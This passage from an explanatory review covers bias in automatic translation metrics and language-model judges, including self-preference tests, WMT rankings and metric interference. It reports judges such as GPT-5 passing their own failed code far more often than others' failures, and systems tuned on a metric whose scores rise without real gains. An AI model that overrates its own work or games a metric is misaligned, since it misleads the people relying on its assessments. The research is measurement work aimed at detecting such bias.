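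In the story study, the judge's scores fell as perplexity rose on all 11 qualities, even surprise and originality, where one might expect unpredictable text to do well. Mixing human and machine stories could produce this result if the machine stories were both more predictable and scored higher, so Tutone and colleagues also analysed the two groups separately. Among the human stories, those with higher perplexity still tended to score lower. Among the machine stories, the relationship disappeared, probably because the judge had given nearly all of them full marks. People's ratings also fell slightly with perplexity, so some preference for predictable writing is normal.

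### Testing both explanations on the same texts

If judges favour their own text because they recognise it, a judge should prefer its own text even to equally predictable text by others, and should not favour predictable text that it didn't write. If familiarity is responsible, a judge should favour any predictable text and show no preference between texts that it finds equally probable. Human text that a judge finds highly predictable would be the best test, since it is familiar to the judge but not written by it.

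In Awuni and colleagues' test of related models, controlling for predictability removed more than half of the judges' preference for their own model families, which fits the familiarity explanation.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) examined both explanations in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using tasks where a program can check the answer, such as writing code that has to pass a set of tests or following instructions like "no commas". They divided how often a judge wrongly passed its own failed answers by how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

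Nine open models were asked whether they had written each of their own answers. On code, the ratio was 1.88 for answers the judge recognised as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't. On the instruction task, the ratios were 1.16 and 1.09, a difference well within the margin of error. On medical advice, where a panel of models decided what was correct, they were 1.01 and 0.78.

Recognition is therefore associated with leniency, most clearly on code, but it may not cause the leniency. A judge may label a program as its own because the program looks correct, and for the same reason it would miss a bug.

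Pombal and colleagues also split the texts into quarters by their perplexity to the judge. In the most predictable quarter, the ratio on code was 1.48, so predictability doesn't explain all of the preference there. The ratio was 1.03 on medical advice and 0.94 on instructions, where little or no preference remained. The estimates for the other quarters were too uncertain to use, and one range ran from 0 to 44.

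Self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two answers side by side than when they checked each one against a list of criteria. This is consistent with judges favouring text they recognise as their own, because Panickssery and colleagues had found that models recognise their own text much better in pairs. A judge that is given one text at a time therefore has less chance to favour its own.

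The largest ratio in the study suggests a third cause. GPT-5 wrongly judged 38 percent of its own failed code tests as passes, but only about 2 percent of other models' failures. Stronger models make subtler mistakes, which explains part of the difference, but GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times more lenient towards itself than towards three strong rivals on tests that it and the rival had both failed. GPT-5 probably repeated its own mistakes when it checked the code, much as judges seem to share the mistakes of similar models.

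Judges' preference for their own output varies. On medical advice, Llama 4 Maverick passed its own failed responses less often than those of unrelated models, with a ratio of 0.71. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that the style of a judge's responses and the data used in the later stages of its training influence self-preference, and that changing them can reduce it.

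## How can bias be told from a correct preference for better machine text?

A metric that scores machine writing above human writing may be right. Deutsch and colleagues assumed that the human references were better than the machine output, which was only partly true of their 2019 translations. Machine translation has improved a lot since then.

### How human translations rank today

WMT's annotators mark errors in the human reference as they do in the competing systems' translations, so the reference gets a rank too. In *REBEAL*, Kim and colleagues tabulate these ranks from the campaigns that used MQM, giving both ranks where WMT had two references for a language pair.

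| Year | Language pair | Rank of the human reference | Reference segments with a marked error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English to German | 1st and 3rd of 16 | 30 |
| 2022 | English to Russian | 1st of 16 | 41 |
| 2022 | English to Chinese | 1st of 13 | 86 |
| 2023 | English to German | 1st of 13 | 59 |
| 2023 | Hebrew to English | 1st of 13 | 30 |
| 2023 | Chinese to English | 12th of 16 | 87 |
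| 2024 | English to German | 6th and 9th of 19 | 42 |
| 2024 | English to Spanish | 8th of 15 | 19 |
| 2024 | Japanese to Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 32 |

A reference came first in five of the six pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of the three in 2024. The error percentages are a poorer guide to quality than these rankings. The English-to-Chinese reference had a marked error in 86 percent of its segments and still came first, while the English-to-Spanish reference had errors in only 19 percent and came eighth. Some annotators are stricter than others, and the English-to-Chinese translations were annotated three times, which gave more chances to find a mistake.

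Most WMT campaigns now use ESA, for which WMT reports a winning group of top entries whose scores are too close to separate. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) put the human reference in that group for 7 of 11 language pairs. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) did so for only 6 of 15, even though some of the human translators had an advantage. Those translating Czech speech first corrected the automatic transcripts by watching the videos, while the competing systems got the videos and the uncorrected transcripts.

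The 2026 results don't continue the trend. Kanojia and colleagues analysed WMT's released human ratings for 16 language pairs and found that translations written by people from scratch ranked first among 44 entries. Machine translations corrected by people (*post-editing*) came eighth when all segments are weighted equally and second when all documents are. This ranking is rough, because human translations were available for only six of the 16 pairs and the raters scored different entries on different passages. Still, it would be wrong to assume that current machine translations are always better than human ones.

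For other kinds of writing, whether people prefer the human text depends on who wrote it. Raters put the highlights published with news articles below most machine summaries, but professional translators nearly always preferred published translations of novels to machine versions. Human-written text varies in quality, so researchers need ratings of the particular texts they use.

### Whose ratings should count?

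Where human text ranks can also depend on who rates it. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators, who could see the whole document, mark errors in the output of the top systems from WMT's 2020 competition for two language pairs. Their ranking differed substantially from WMT's crowdworker ranking, and they clearly preferred the human translations to the machine ones. Some automatic metrics agreed with the professionals better than the crowdworkers did. A metric could therefore look fair or biased on the same translations, depending on which group's ratings researchers compared it with.

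Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, found that the time raters spend matters too. They took 497 English passages from WMT's 2024 test, each with a human translation into Russian and translations by seven strong machine systems. Thirteen professional translators annotated the translations using a new protocol. In-house raters, native Russian speakers with good English but not necessarily translators, used ESA in nearly the same way as WMT. The table compares both groups with WMT's original raters. Its last two columns show where the human translation ranked among the eight translations, first by overall score and then by the usual MQM penalties for major and minor errors.

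| Raters | Median time per translated passage | Errors marked per passage | Rank by overall score | Rank by errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT's raters | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 3rd | 1st |
| In-house raters | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 3rd | 4th |
| Professional translators | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | 1st | 3rd |

The in-house raters found five times as many errors as WMT's raters, who had almost the same instructions, so the difference must come mostly from the people and the time they took. The professionals' results are harder to compare because their protocol also differed. Most of the researchers work at Yandex, which had a system in the test, but that system came only fifth in the professionals' overall scores.

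The professionals scored accuracy and fluency separately, and the human translation's rank depends on how the two are weighted. It came third on accuracy, with 80.8 out of 100 against 83.7 for the best machine system, Dubformer, and first on fluency, with 87.1 against Dubformer's 84.1. When the two scores are weighted equally, the human translation leads by 0.07 points, which is effectively a tie. Dubformer leads if accuracy counts for more than about 51 percent of the total. No single weighting is correct for every purpose, since fluency matters more in a novel and accuracy matters more in a safety manual.

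A metric can be "biased" against human text just because it gives accuracy more weight than the raters do. This bias would disappear if the raters also scored accuracy alone.

Raters can also score machine-drafted text highly. In the 2026 data that Kanojia and colleagues analysed, post-edited translations had fewer marked errors per segment than translations from scratch (0.81 against 1.22), but slightly more major ones (0.36 against 0.30). With the usual penalties of 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one, the two are almost level, losing about 2.3 and 2.4 points per segment respectively, although the raters' overall scores favoured translation from scratch. The passages were not all the same, so small differences mean little.

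### The residual test

Once there are trustworthy ratings, we can test whether a metric scores human text as it scores machine text of the same quality. A *residual* is the difference between an actual value and the value predicted by a fitted line. The test has three steps:

1. Have experts rate the output of several machine systems and some human text for the same inputs, without telling them which is which.
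2. Using the machine systems only, fit a line that predicts the expert rating from the metric score.
3. Use the line to predict the expert rating of the human text, and subtract the prediction from the actual rating.

In this invented example, the metric and the experts both use a scale from 0 to 100. The line that best fits the five machine systems is expert rating = metric score − 5.

| Text | Metric score | Expert rating | Predicted rating | Residual |
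|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 72 | 68 | 67 | 1 |
| System B | 76 | 70 | 71 | −1 |
| System C | 80 | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| System D | 84 | 78 | 79 | −1 |
| System E | 88 | 84 | 83 | 1 |
| Human text | 78 | 80 | 73 | 7 |

The metric gives the human text 78. Experts would rate a machine text with that score at about 73, but they gave the human text 80, so the metric underrates it by 7 points compared with machine text. Comparing 78 with 80 directly gives a gap of only 2, because it ignores the 5 extra points that the metric gives to every machine system.

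If the experts had given the human text 72, the residual would be −1, and ranking that text below Systems C, D and E would be correct.

The human text has to be left out of the fit because it would pull the line towards itself and hide part of the bias. Including it here would reduce the residual from 7 to 5.7.

A residual of 7 for human text also has to be compared with the residuals for machine systems. In the example, those are no larger than 1, so 7 stands out, but real metrics can be much less consistent. Kanojia and colleagues used MetricX to help choose machine translations as pseudo-references. The raters gave those from Google's TranslateGemma an average of 54.1 out of 100, compared with 80.9 for those from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Yet MetricX had given TranslateGemma the better average score across all the candidates for the same documents (4.63 against 5.11, where lower is better). If a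 metric can misjudge one machine system relative to another by more than 20 points, a 7-point residual for human text is unremarkable.

Rater noise also limits how small a residual can be detected. If ratings of the same translation have a standard deviation of 16 points, roughly as in *Hy-MT3*, and each of 100 passages gets one rating, the uncertainty in the average is about 16 / √100, or 1.6 points. A residual of 7 points would be well outside that range. This holds only if many different people do the rating, because one person's tastes would not average out.

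Researchers should also fit the line to averages for whole systems where they can, because noise in the metric's scores for single passages can make an unbiased metric look biased. Suppose a metric has no bias but is so noisy that only half the variation in its scores for machine passages reflects quality. Machine passages average 75 on both the metric and expert scales, and human passages average 85 on both. Because of the noise, the fitted line rises by only half a point of expert rating for each point of metric score. It therefore predicts a rating of 80 for the human text, and the metric appears to underrate that text by 5 points. Averaging each system's scores over a few hundred passages removes most of this noise but leaves fewer points for fitting the line. With five systems, one unusual system can tilt it.

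A residual doesn't show whether the metric underrates the human text because people wrote it or because it is shorter, less literal or less like the source in sentence structure. Adding length or another measurable property to the fit shows how much of the residual that property accounts for.

### A real case from 2026

WMT's 2026 evaluation provides a rough version of this test, using ranks instead of scores. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, prompted GPT-4.1 mini to find errors in fluency, accuracy and consistency without a reference. Each error has a severity from 1 to 4, and a passage's score is minus the sum of its errors' severities.

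Machine translations that people had corrected ranked first or second in all six language pairs where they were available, above almost all the uncorrected machine translations, with an average rank of 1.3. Human translations from scratch had an average rank of 13.3 over seven pairs, behind many machine systems. The judge therefore did not mark down human work in general.

Kim, Park and Kim suggested that the judge may have correctly preferred polished text to a first draft, or that it may have been more tolerant of translations that stay close to the source's structure and penalised the freer choices of people translating from scratch. They pointed out that only human ratings could show which explanation was right. The ratings that Kanojia and colleagues analysed put translations from scratch first, which supports the second explanation and suggests that the judge underrated them.

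The comparison is weakened by the fact that the two analyses cover different sets of language pairs, and some pairs in the judge's ranking involve small languages such as Ligurian, which GPT-4.1 mini may judge poorly. But in Czech to German, English to Icelandic and English to Estonian, which both analyses include, the judge ranked the translations from scratch only 15th, 8th and 9th.

### The crossed test

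Expert ratings are expensive, and researchers who only want to know whether a judge favours its own model can do without them. They need at least two evaluators and two systems, with each evaluator related to one of the systems. Suppose evaluator A is built on the same model as system a, and evaluator B on the same model as system b:

| | System a | System b | Lead of a over b |
|---|---|---|---|
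| Evaluator A | 88 | 80 | 8 |
| Evaluator B | 82 | 84 | −2 |

Each evaluator puts its own system first. The measure of self-preference is the difference between the two leads, which statisticians call an *interaction*:

(88 − 80) − (82 − 84) = 10

The interaction is unaffected by an evaluator's overall generosity or by a real difference in quality between the systems, both of which confuse simpler comparisons. If evaluator A added 5 points to every score, the lead it gives system a would still be 8. If system a were really better by another 6 points, its lead under both evaluators would grow by 6, and the difference between those leads would still be 10. The studies that kept the answers the same and changed the judge relied on the same idea.

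The 10-point result is the sum of two preferences, A's for system a and B's for system b, and the four scores can't show how it divides between them. If each evaluator favours its own system by 5 points, system a is really 3 points better. If A's preference accounts for all 10, system a is really 2 points worse. More evaluators and systems help, particularly evaluators unrelated to any of the systems.

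The larger weakness is that any preference the evaluators share cancels out. Here are the same scores with a human text and some expert ratings added:

| | System a | System b | Average of the two systems | Human text | Machine lead over human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | 88 | 80 | 84 | 75 | 9 |
| Evaluator B | 82 | 84 | 83 | 74 | 9 |
| Experts | 78 | 75 | 76.5 | 82 | −5.5 |

Both evaluators score machine text 9 points above human text. The crossed test therefore gives 9 − 9 = 0, the same result as if the machine text really were 9 points better. The experts score the human text 5.5 points higher, so both evaluators favour machine text by 14.5 points compared with the experts. Adding more evaluators would not reveal this gap if they all shared it.

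Judges from different companies could well share a bias, since their models learned from similar text. A crossed test that finds no self-preference therefore does not show whether the judges treat human writing fairly.

### A statistical model that uses both

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, combined human ratings with a crossed design. They fitted the following regression, a formula whose unknown numbers are estimated from the data, to the scores that language-model judges gave:

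judge's score = baseline + β × human score + γ (if the judge wrote the text) + λ (if a related model wrote it) + error

The baseline accounts for how high each judge tends to score and for differences between the qualities being scored, such as helpfulness and conciseness. β measures how closely the judge's scores follow the human ratings. γ is the self-bias, the extra score a judge gives its own text over another model's text that people rated equally. λ is the corresponding extra score for text by models from the judge's family.

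In one of their illustrations, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If the judge and another model each write a text that people rate at 0.5, the judge gives the other model 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and itself 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65. Human scores are needed because a judge can be biased without ranking itself first. With the same β and γ, a judge would give its own text 0.49 if people rated it at 0.3, and would give another model's clearly better text, rated at 0.6, only 0.48. Without the human scores, we would conclude that the judge treated the two texts almost equally.

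The method was applied to nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families. Each model answered 596 prompts asking for summaries or answers to questions, then judged the answers of all nine. Three trained people also rated each of the 5,364 answers on six qualities.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than human ratings justified. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias. The smallest Llama model underrated its own answers, mainly by scoring their faithfulness to the prompt too low. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

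The effects were small in absolute terms but large compared with the differences between good models. Most of the judges' average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0, and a gap of 0.02 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o would be about the size of the bias. The findings held when Spiliopoulou and colleagues controlled for answer length and when they removed the two weakest models.

The estimates depend on how good the human ratings are. All three raters gave the same score 81 percent of the time, but most answers were good, so much of that agreement could have come from chance. Agreement corrected for chance averaged only 0.28. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that variable human ratings can inflate the estimated bias.

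Noise in the human scores causes error here for the same reason that a noisy metric does in the residual test. Suppose a judge is fair and its own answers really are 0.2 better than the others, but half the variation in the human scores is noise. The regression then estimates β as 0.5 instead of 1, so it predicts that the judge will score its own answers only 0.1 higher than the others and attributes the remaining 0.1 to self-bias.

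All the answers in this experiment came from models, so the results don't show how the judges treat human writing. But Spiliopoulou and colleagues note that the method can measure other biases, given a comparison group that the bias doesn't affect and a trusted set of scores. To test for a bias against human writing, researchers could add human-written answers to the experiment and a term for human authorship to the regression. The term's coefficient would be negative if the judge scored human text lower than equally good machine text.

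If the human text is better than the machine text, noise in the ratings makes the regression predict too small a lead for it. A fair judge then appears to favour human writing, and a judge biased against human writing appears less biased than it is. The residual test can instead exaggerate the bias in this situation, because the noise that matters there is in the metric scores. So if the human text is better and the regression still shows that the judge underrates it, rater noise is not a plausible explanation.

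Spiliopoulou and colleagues also tried replacing the human scores with the average scores of judges from other model families, and got similar estimates of self-bias. This substitution is useful where human ratings are scarce, but it would not work for the term that measures bias against human writing. If every family of judges underrated human text by 10 points, the panel's average would be 10 points too low, and the regression would estimate the bias as zero.

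## What happens when a system is tuned on the metric that scores it?

Developers use metrics to build their systems as well as to score them, so the systems learn to produce text that the metric overrates. Human translators don't tune their work on a metric, so their scores get no such boost. Because tuning can change the bias, researchers may not be able to measure it once and then allow for it, as they do in the residual and crossed tests.

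### How a metric gets into a system

The simplest way to tune a system's output to a metric is to rerank candidates by the metric's score. *Minimum Bayes risk decoding* does something similar with a metric that normally needs a human reference. The system treats each candidate as a pseudo-reference for the others and outputs the one with the highest average similarity to the rest. Suppose the similarity scores are 0.9 for candidates A and B, 0.7 for B and C, and 0.6 for A and C. The averages are 0.75 for A, 0.80 for B and 0.65 for C, so the system outputs B. With 128 candidates, this takes about 16,000 comparisons per passage.

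Developers can also use a metric during training. They can train the system only on the examples that the metric scores highest, which is called data filtering, or use the metric's score as a reward, so that the system becomes more likely to write high-scoring text.

These methods are common. Kocmi and colleagues report that eleven of the 36 teams in WMT's 2025 translation task used minimum Bayes risk decoding. Fifteen entries used more elaborate data filtering, for example with CometKiwi or a language-model judge. The organisers supplied CometKiwi scores for most of the recommended training data.

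In *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) use the term *metric interference* for tuning and evaluating a system with the same or related metrics. They expected it to distort scores more when the metric chooses the output directly than when it only influences training.

### Why the chosen text's score is too high

The table shows five invented candidate translations of one sentence. The first metric is noisy but unbiased because its random errors cancel out. The second makes the same errors and also adds 8 points for literal wording.

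| Candidate | Wording | True quality | Unbiased metric | Biased metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Idiomatic | 84 | 81 | 81 |
| B | Idiomatic | 80 | 84 | 84 |
| C | Idiomatic | 78 | 76 | 76 |
| D | Literal | 75 | 78 | 86 |
| E | Literal | 73 | 71 | 79 |
| Average | | 78 | 78 | 81.2 |

Reranking with the unbiased metric selects B, whose score of 84 is 4 points too high. Some overstatement is expected, because a candidate is more likely to rank first if the metric's error favours it. Reranking improves quality by 2 points over the average candidate, but the metric shows a gain of 6. A human translation with a true quality of 80 would score 80 on average, because nobody selected it for its score. Even an unbiased metric would therefore put B ahead of an equally good human translation.

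Reranking with the biased metric selects candidate D, whose score of 86 is 11 points too high. D's actual quality is 3 points below the candidates' average, so reranking lowers quality.

Scoring the chosen text with a different metric solves only part of the problem. A second metric with its own random errors and no bias would give B its correct average of 80. But if the second metric also added 8 points for literal wording, D would average 83 and still rank above B.

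Suppose quality and the metric's errors are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 3 and 4 points. The scores then have a standard deviation of 5. If a system picks the highest-scoring of 20 candidates, that score is typically 1.87 standard deviations, or 9.3 points, above average. Only 9/25 of the variance in scores comes from quality, so the chosen candidate's quality is typically only 3.4 points above average. With 128 candidates, the score gain is about 13 points and the quality gain is about 4.7.

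### The 2024 and 2025 translation rankings

WMT gets more entries than its raters can assess, so in 2024 and 2025 the organisers ranked them automatically and sent only some of them to human raters. The 2024 ranking averaged MetricX, which used the human reference, and CometKiwi, which did not. To limit bias, the organisers chose two metrics built on different models.

Tower, a 70-billion-parameter system from Unbabel, ranked first in the automatic evaluation for all 11 language pairs. Human raters put it in the top group of machine systems for eight of them. They scored four machine systems above Tower for English to Spanish, and for English to Icelandic they gave Tower 80.2 and the best machine system 84.3.

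Kocmi and colleagues said in their 2024 findings that Tower's advantage probably came from using the ranking metric, COMET, in minimum Bayes risk decoding. The ranking actually used CometKiwi, a reference-free relative of COMET, so the advantage probably came from decoding with a related metric.

The gap was wider in 2025. The automatic ranking combined five scores. Three were reference-free: CometKiwi and two language-model judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A, both using GEMBA. The other two, MetricX and XCOMET, used references where they existed. Shy-hunyuan-MT, built on a 7-billion-parameter Hunyuan model, came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair except English to Bhojpuri. It ranked first automatically in all the pairs below, but human raters often placed it much lower. Ranks include the human translation as an entry, and a range means the raters' scores did not clearly separate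 the system from its neighbours.

| Language pair | Human rank | Its human score (0–100) | Best machine score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 2–4 of 19 | 88.2 | 88.4 |
| English to Czech | 2 of 20 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| English to Russian | 2 of 19 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| Czech to German | 4–7 of 21 | 87.2 | 90.7 |
| English to Estonian | 5–6 of 19 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| English to Icelandic | 5 of 19 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
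| English to Japanese | 8–12 of 19 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 of 19 | 3.2 | 77.0 |

Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the system's training may explain the difference. Its developers used reinforcement learning, with scores from a larger version of XCOMET and from GEMBA running on DeepSeek V3 as the reward. The automatic ranking included metrics closely related to both.

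The Arabic result probably has another cause. Systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety that WMT asked for, and metrics that aren't given the target language can easily miss this.

The separate scores for English to Czech show which metrics were responsible. All three trained metrics put Shy-hunyuan-MT first, and XCOMET gave it 0.639 against 0.574 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both judges and the human raters scored Gemini slightly higher. Laniqo, a system that used minimum Bayes risk decoding and reranking, had the second-highest XCOMET score, 0.608. The judges gave it 67 and 70 out of 100, far below the leaders, and human raters ranked it between 17th and 19th of 20.

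Before the human results were ready, the organisers warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) that the automatic ranking might favour systems that rerank their outputs. They had combined several metrics to reduce the effect, but noted that trained metrics tend to agree with one another and that developers may also have tuned systems on judges.

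The automatic ranking also mattered for systems that human raters never saw, because it became their official result.

### Does it help to evaluate with a different metric?

Developers who tune on one metric often report results on another. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested whether this is safe. They had Gemini 1.0 Pro write 128 candidate translations of each passage in 14 language pairs, then used various metrics to choose among them. The baseline was greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token.

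Each metric gave its best score to the translations selected with it. Trained metrics also gave high scores to translations selected with other trained metrics. Reranking with the reference-free MetricX raised the average XCOMET score from 82.3 to 84.4 and a CometKiwi score from 76.8 to 78.3, while BLEU fell from 26.4 to 17.6. Yet human raters generally scored these translations worse than the greedy ones. The higher XCOMET and CometKiwi scores therefore did not reflect an improvement that raters could see, even though both metrics belong to a different family from MetricX.

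Pombal and colleagues looked at single passages to see how this happens. They first compared translations from a 70-billion-parameter version of Tower with those from a 7-billion-parameter one. For more than 70 percent of English-to-Chinese passages, COMET ranked the two translations in the same order as chrF, a metric that counts shared sequences of characters. The researchers then compared the small model's greedy output with translations chosen from 20 of its candidates using COMET. In about a third of the passages, the chosen translation scored higher than the greedy output on COMET but lower on chrF.

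That disagreement alone doesn't show that COMET was wrong, since chrF penalises good translations that are worded differently from the reference. But comparing COMET with human scores from WMT's 2024 test revealed a similar distortion. Choosing with BLEURT, another trained metric, also distorted COMET's scores, though less strongly.

Language-model judges have the same problem. Choosing candidates with Prometheus 2, an open judge model, raised the average Prometheus 2 score for Chinese-to-English translation from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered the COMET score from 81.6 to 80.8.

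For data filtering, Pombal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million. They chose the examples either at random or by highest score on one of three reference-free metrics. The table shows the English-to-Chinese results.

| Training examples chosen by | CometKiwi score | XCOMET score | MetricX error score (lower is better) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
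| Random selection | 67.8 | 69.5 | 3.93 | 21.7 |
| CometKiwi | 73.0 | 73.2 | 2.59 | 26.2 |
| XCOMET | 68.5 | 74.8 | 3.30 | 24.2 |
| MetricX | 72.1 | 73.8 | 2.44 | 23.1 |

Each trained metric gave its best score to the model trained on its own selection, so the scores can't show which metric filters best. But all three filtered models beat random selection on every measure in the table, including BLEU, which wasn't used for filtering. That suggests a real improvement, although no human rated the translations.

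### When do human ratings improve?

Tuning on a metric can make translations better, as it did when Freitag and colleagues used minimum Bayes risk decoding with BLEURT. Direct Quality Optimization, a method published in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*, trains a translation model to prefer the outputs that a reference-free metric scores higher. Human evaluation confirmed the gains. The model also improved in languages not used in the tuning, which would be surprising if it had only learned the metric's quirks.

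Shy-hunyuan-MT was also in the top group for ten language pairs among entries that used openly licensed models of at most 20 billion parameters. Human raters ranked Algharb, a 14-billion-parameter system that used minimum Bayes risk decoding and reranking, first for English-to-Chinese translation, ahead of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. WMT didn't test versions of these systems without the metrics, so we can't tell how much the metrics contributed.

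Kovacs and colleagues compared translations chosen with a metric to those from greedy decoding. Professional raters marked errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs, and the same rater scored every version of a passage. Choosing with a single metric generally gave no improvement, and sometimes the result was significantly worse. For instance, reranking with MetricX worsened English-to-Malayalam translations, and minimum Bayes risk decoding with MetricX worsened Chinese-to-English translations.

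Kovacs and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the gains in earlier studies. Older systems produced clumsy text, and metrics were good at identifying the more fluent candidates. Gemini's greedy output was already fluent, and raters scored it above the professional reference translations in all six language pairs. In most pairs, choosing candidates with one metric led to more accuracy errors, which could outweigh any improvement in fluency.

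In one example, a Chinese customer describes asking whether an order had been shipped. The seller replied that it had not, but could go out that afternoon. Minimum Bayes risk decoding with MetricX chose a translation in which the seller says "they don't have it in stock yet". MetricX compared the candidate translations only with one another, not with the Chinese source, so it could favour a mistake that many of them shared.

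The bell-curve calculation also shows how real gains can disappear while scores keep rising. If better systems reduce the standard deviation of the candidates' quality from 3 points to 1 and the metric's errors stay the same, choosing the best of 20 still raises the score by 7.7 points. The real gain falls from 3.4 points to less than half a point, which a small bias towards worse text could cancel. Kanojia and colleagues found that CometKiwi's scores were almost unrelated to human ratings among the best 2025 translations, which suggests that some metrics are already close to the point where choosing by score brings no real gain.

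### Reducing the effect

Kovacs and colleagues got better results by combining metrics. They ranked the 128 candidates under each metric, then chose the candidate with the best average rank. Human raters scored one such combination significantly higher than greedy decoding, and it had the best human score in five of the six language pairs. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that different metrics overrate different bad translations, so a mistake that one metric misses is less likely to be missed by all of them. In the shipping example, CometKiwi and COMET both gave the out-of-stock translation a lower score than the greedy one. Combining metrics this way improves the translations, but it doesn't make automatic scores a fair measure of them.

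Pombal and colleagues tried to correct the scores with a method called MintAdjust. It uses translations from a system that was not tuned on COMET to learn how COMET scores normally relate to those of other metrics. It then predicts the COMET score the tuned system should have received, without any human ratings.

In comparisons between Tower and other systems in WMT's 2024 data, MintAdjust and ordinary COMET both scored 0.828 on soft pairwise accuracy, WMT's measure of agreement with human rankings. Against three strong rivals, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, MintAdjust scored 0.685 and COMET 0.678. Replacing COMET with XCOMET, MetricX or CometKiwi gave slightly lower accuracy in both comparisons, so switching metrics would not have helped.

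The correction worked better with other inputs. MintAdjust reached 0.866 when it learned from all the other systems and used only reference-based metrics. With only reference-free metrics, it scored 0.820, the same as a simple average of those metrics.

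## Are metrics that use human references less biased?

Deutsch and colleagues concluded from their argument that researchers should keep investing in human references. A reference-based metric also has a highest-scoring output, and for metrics that count matching words it is an exact copy of the reference. But a person wrote the reference, so the metric pulls systems towards human writing. Systems also can't search for this output while translating, as they can with Prism-src, because they don't see the reference.

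Liu and colleagues' results partly support this, because BARTScore and similar metrics favoured summaries from their own underlying models much less when they had a human reference. But references give incomplete protection. Trained reference-based metrics such as COMET also have an underlying model, and developers can tune a system on them in advance using other passages that have references. References also introduce faults of their own.

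### One good translation among many

A metric that counts matches with the reference takes points off good translations that are worded differently, as with "sick" in the hangover sentence. Kim and colleagues analysed passages from WMT's 2024 English-to-German test, which had two human translations of each passage. In 73 of the passages they analysed, annotators had found no errors in either translation. When one translation served as the reference for the other, chrF gave these passages an average score of 59.9 out of 100, so harmless differences in wording lost them about 40 points.

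Trained metrics did much better. On the same passages, xCOMET, which uses the reference, averaged 0.961 out of 1, and the reference-free CometKiwi averaged 0.963.

Penalising translations for departing from the reference's wording changes their ranking if some writers are more likely than others to choose that wording, but not if the penalty falls equally on every translation. The way people translate makes unequal penalties likely.

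### Traces of the source language

Human translators often keep some of the source's word order and sentence structure, a style that researchers call *translationese*. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (Freitag, Grangier and Caswell, 2020) gives the example of a headline about the bells of St. Martin's falling silent as churches in Harlem struggle. The ordinary German translation follows the English clause by clause. A linguist's paraphrase reverses the order: "The problems in Harlem's churches make the bells of St. Martin fall silent."

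With the ordinary translation as the reference, the German paraphrase matches nine of its twelve words but only five of its eleven pairs of neighbouring words. A machine that translates literally would match far more. So a reference-based metric can also favour machine output over human writing if the reference is literal and the other human translation is not.

To test whether better references would help, Freitag and colleagues commissioned a second professional translation of WMT's 2019 English-to-German test set. Other linguists then paraphrased both translations. The linguists changed very little in a trial with 100 sentences, so the researchers asked them to rewrite each sentence as much as possible. Raters scored every version from 0 to 100 for how well it conveyed the source. The table shows these scores and how well BLEU's ranking of 22 systems agreed with the human ranking when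 BLEU used each reference.

| Reference | Human rating | Rank correlation of BLEU with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's original reference | 85.3 | 0.72 |
| Second professional translation | 86.7 | 0.76 |
| Paraphrase of the original | 81.8 | 0.79 |
| Paraphrase of the second translation | 80.8 | 0.77 |
| Best-rated of the four for each sentence | 95.3 | 0.79 |

The paraphrases got lower ratings than the translations they came from but produced better rankings when used as references, so a more accurate reference is not always more useful. The raters may have marked the paraphrases down partly because a translation is harder to check when its structure differs from the source.

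Raising the correlation from 0.72 to 0.79 is a modest gain, putting about eight more of the 231 system pairs in the right order. But many of those pairs were easy to rank because the systems varied widely in quality, and the paraphrases also helped with cases that BLEU had handled badly. One was *back-translation*, in which developers create extra training examples by machine-translating ordinary German text into English. People found the output of systems trained this way more fluent, but BLEU with standard references often missed the improvement. With paraphrased references, BLEU's ranking matched the human one.

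Adding more references helped less than one might expect. BLEU can count a match with any of several references, but its correlation was 0.75 both with the two professional translations and with all four texts. Two translations that both follow the English structure still favour literal output. The paraphrases added few new matches because most of the word sequences they shared with the systems' output were already in the ordinary translations.

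### References with errors

References can also be wrong, and they no longer reliably outrank the best machine translations. In *REBEAL*, Kim and colleagues tested how metrics react to damaged references. They took 705 English passages with human-corrected translations into German, Chinese and Korean, and made seven damaged versions of each translation. Native speakers compared a sample of the damaged references with the originals, and preferred the originals 99.8 percent of the time and called the rest ties.

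Three of the eight metrics tested don't use a reference, so damaging the reference couldn't affect them. The table covers the other five, including UniTE, another trained metric. It shows how often the same machine translation scored higher with the damaged reference than with the clean one. For a reliable metric, this would be close to 0 percent.

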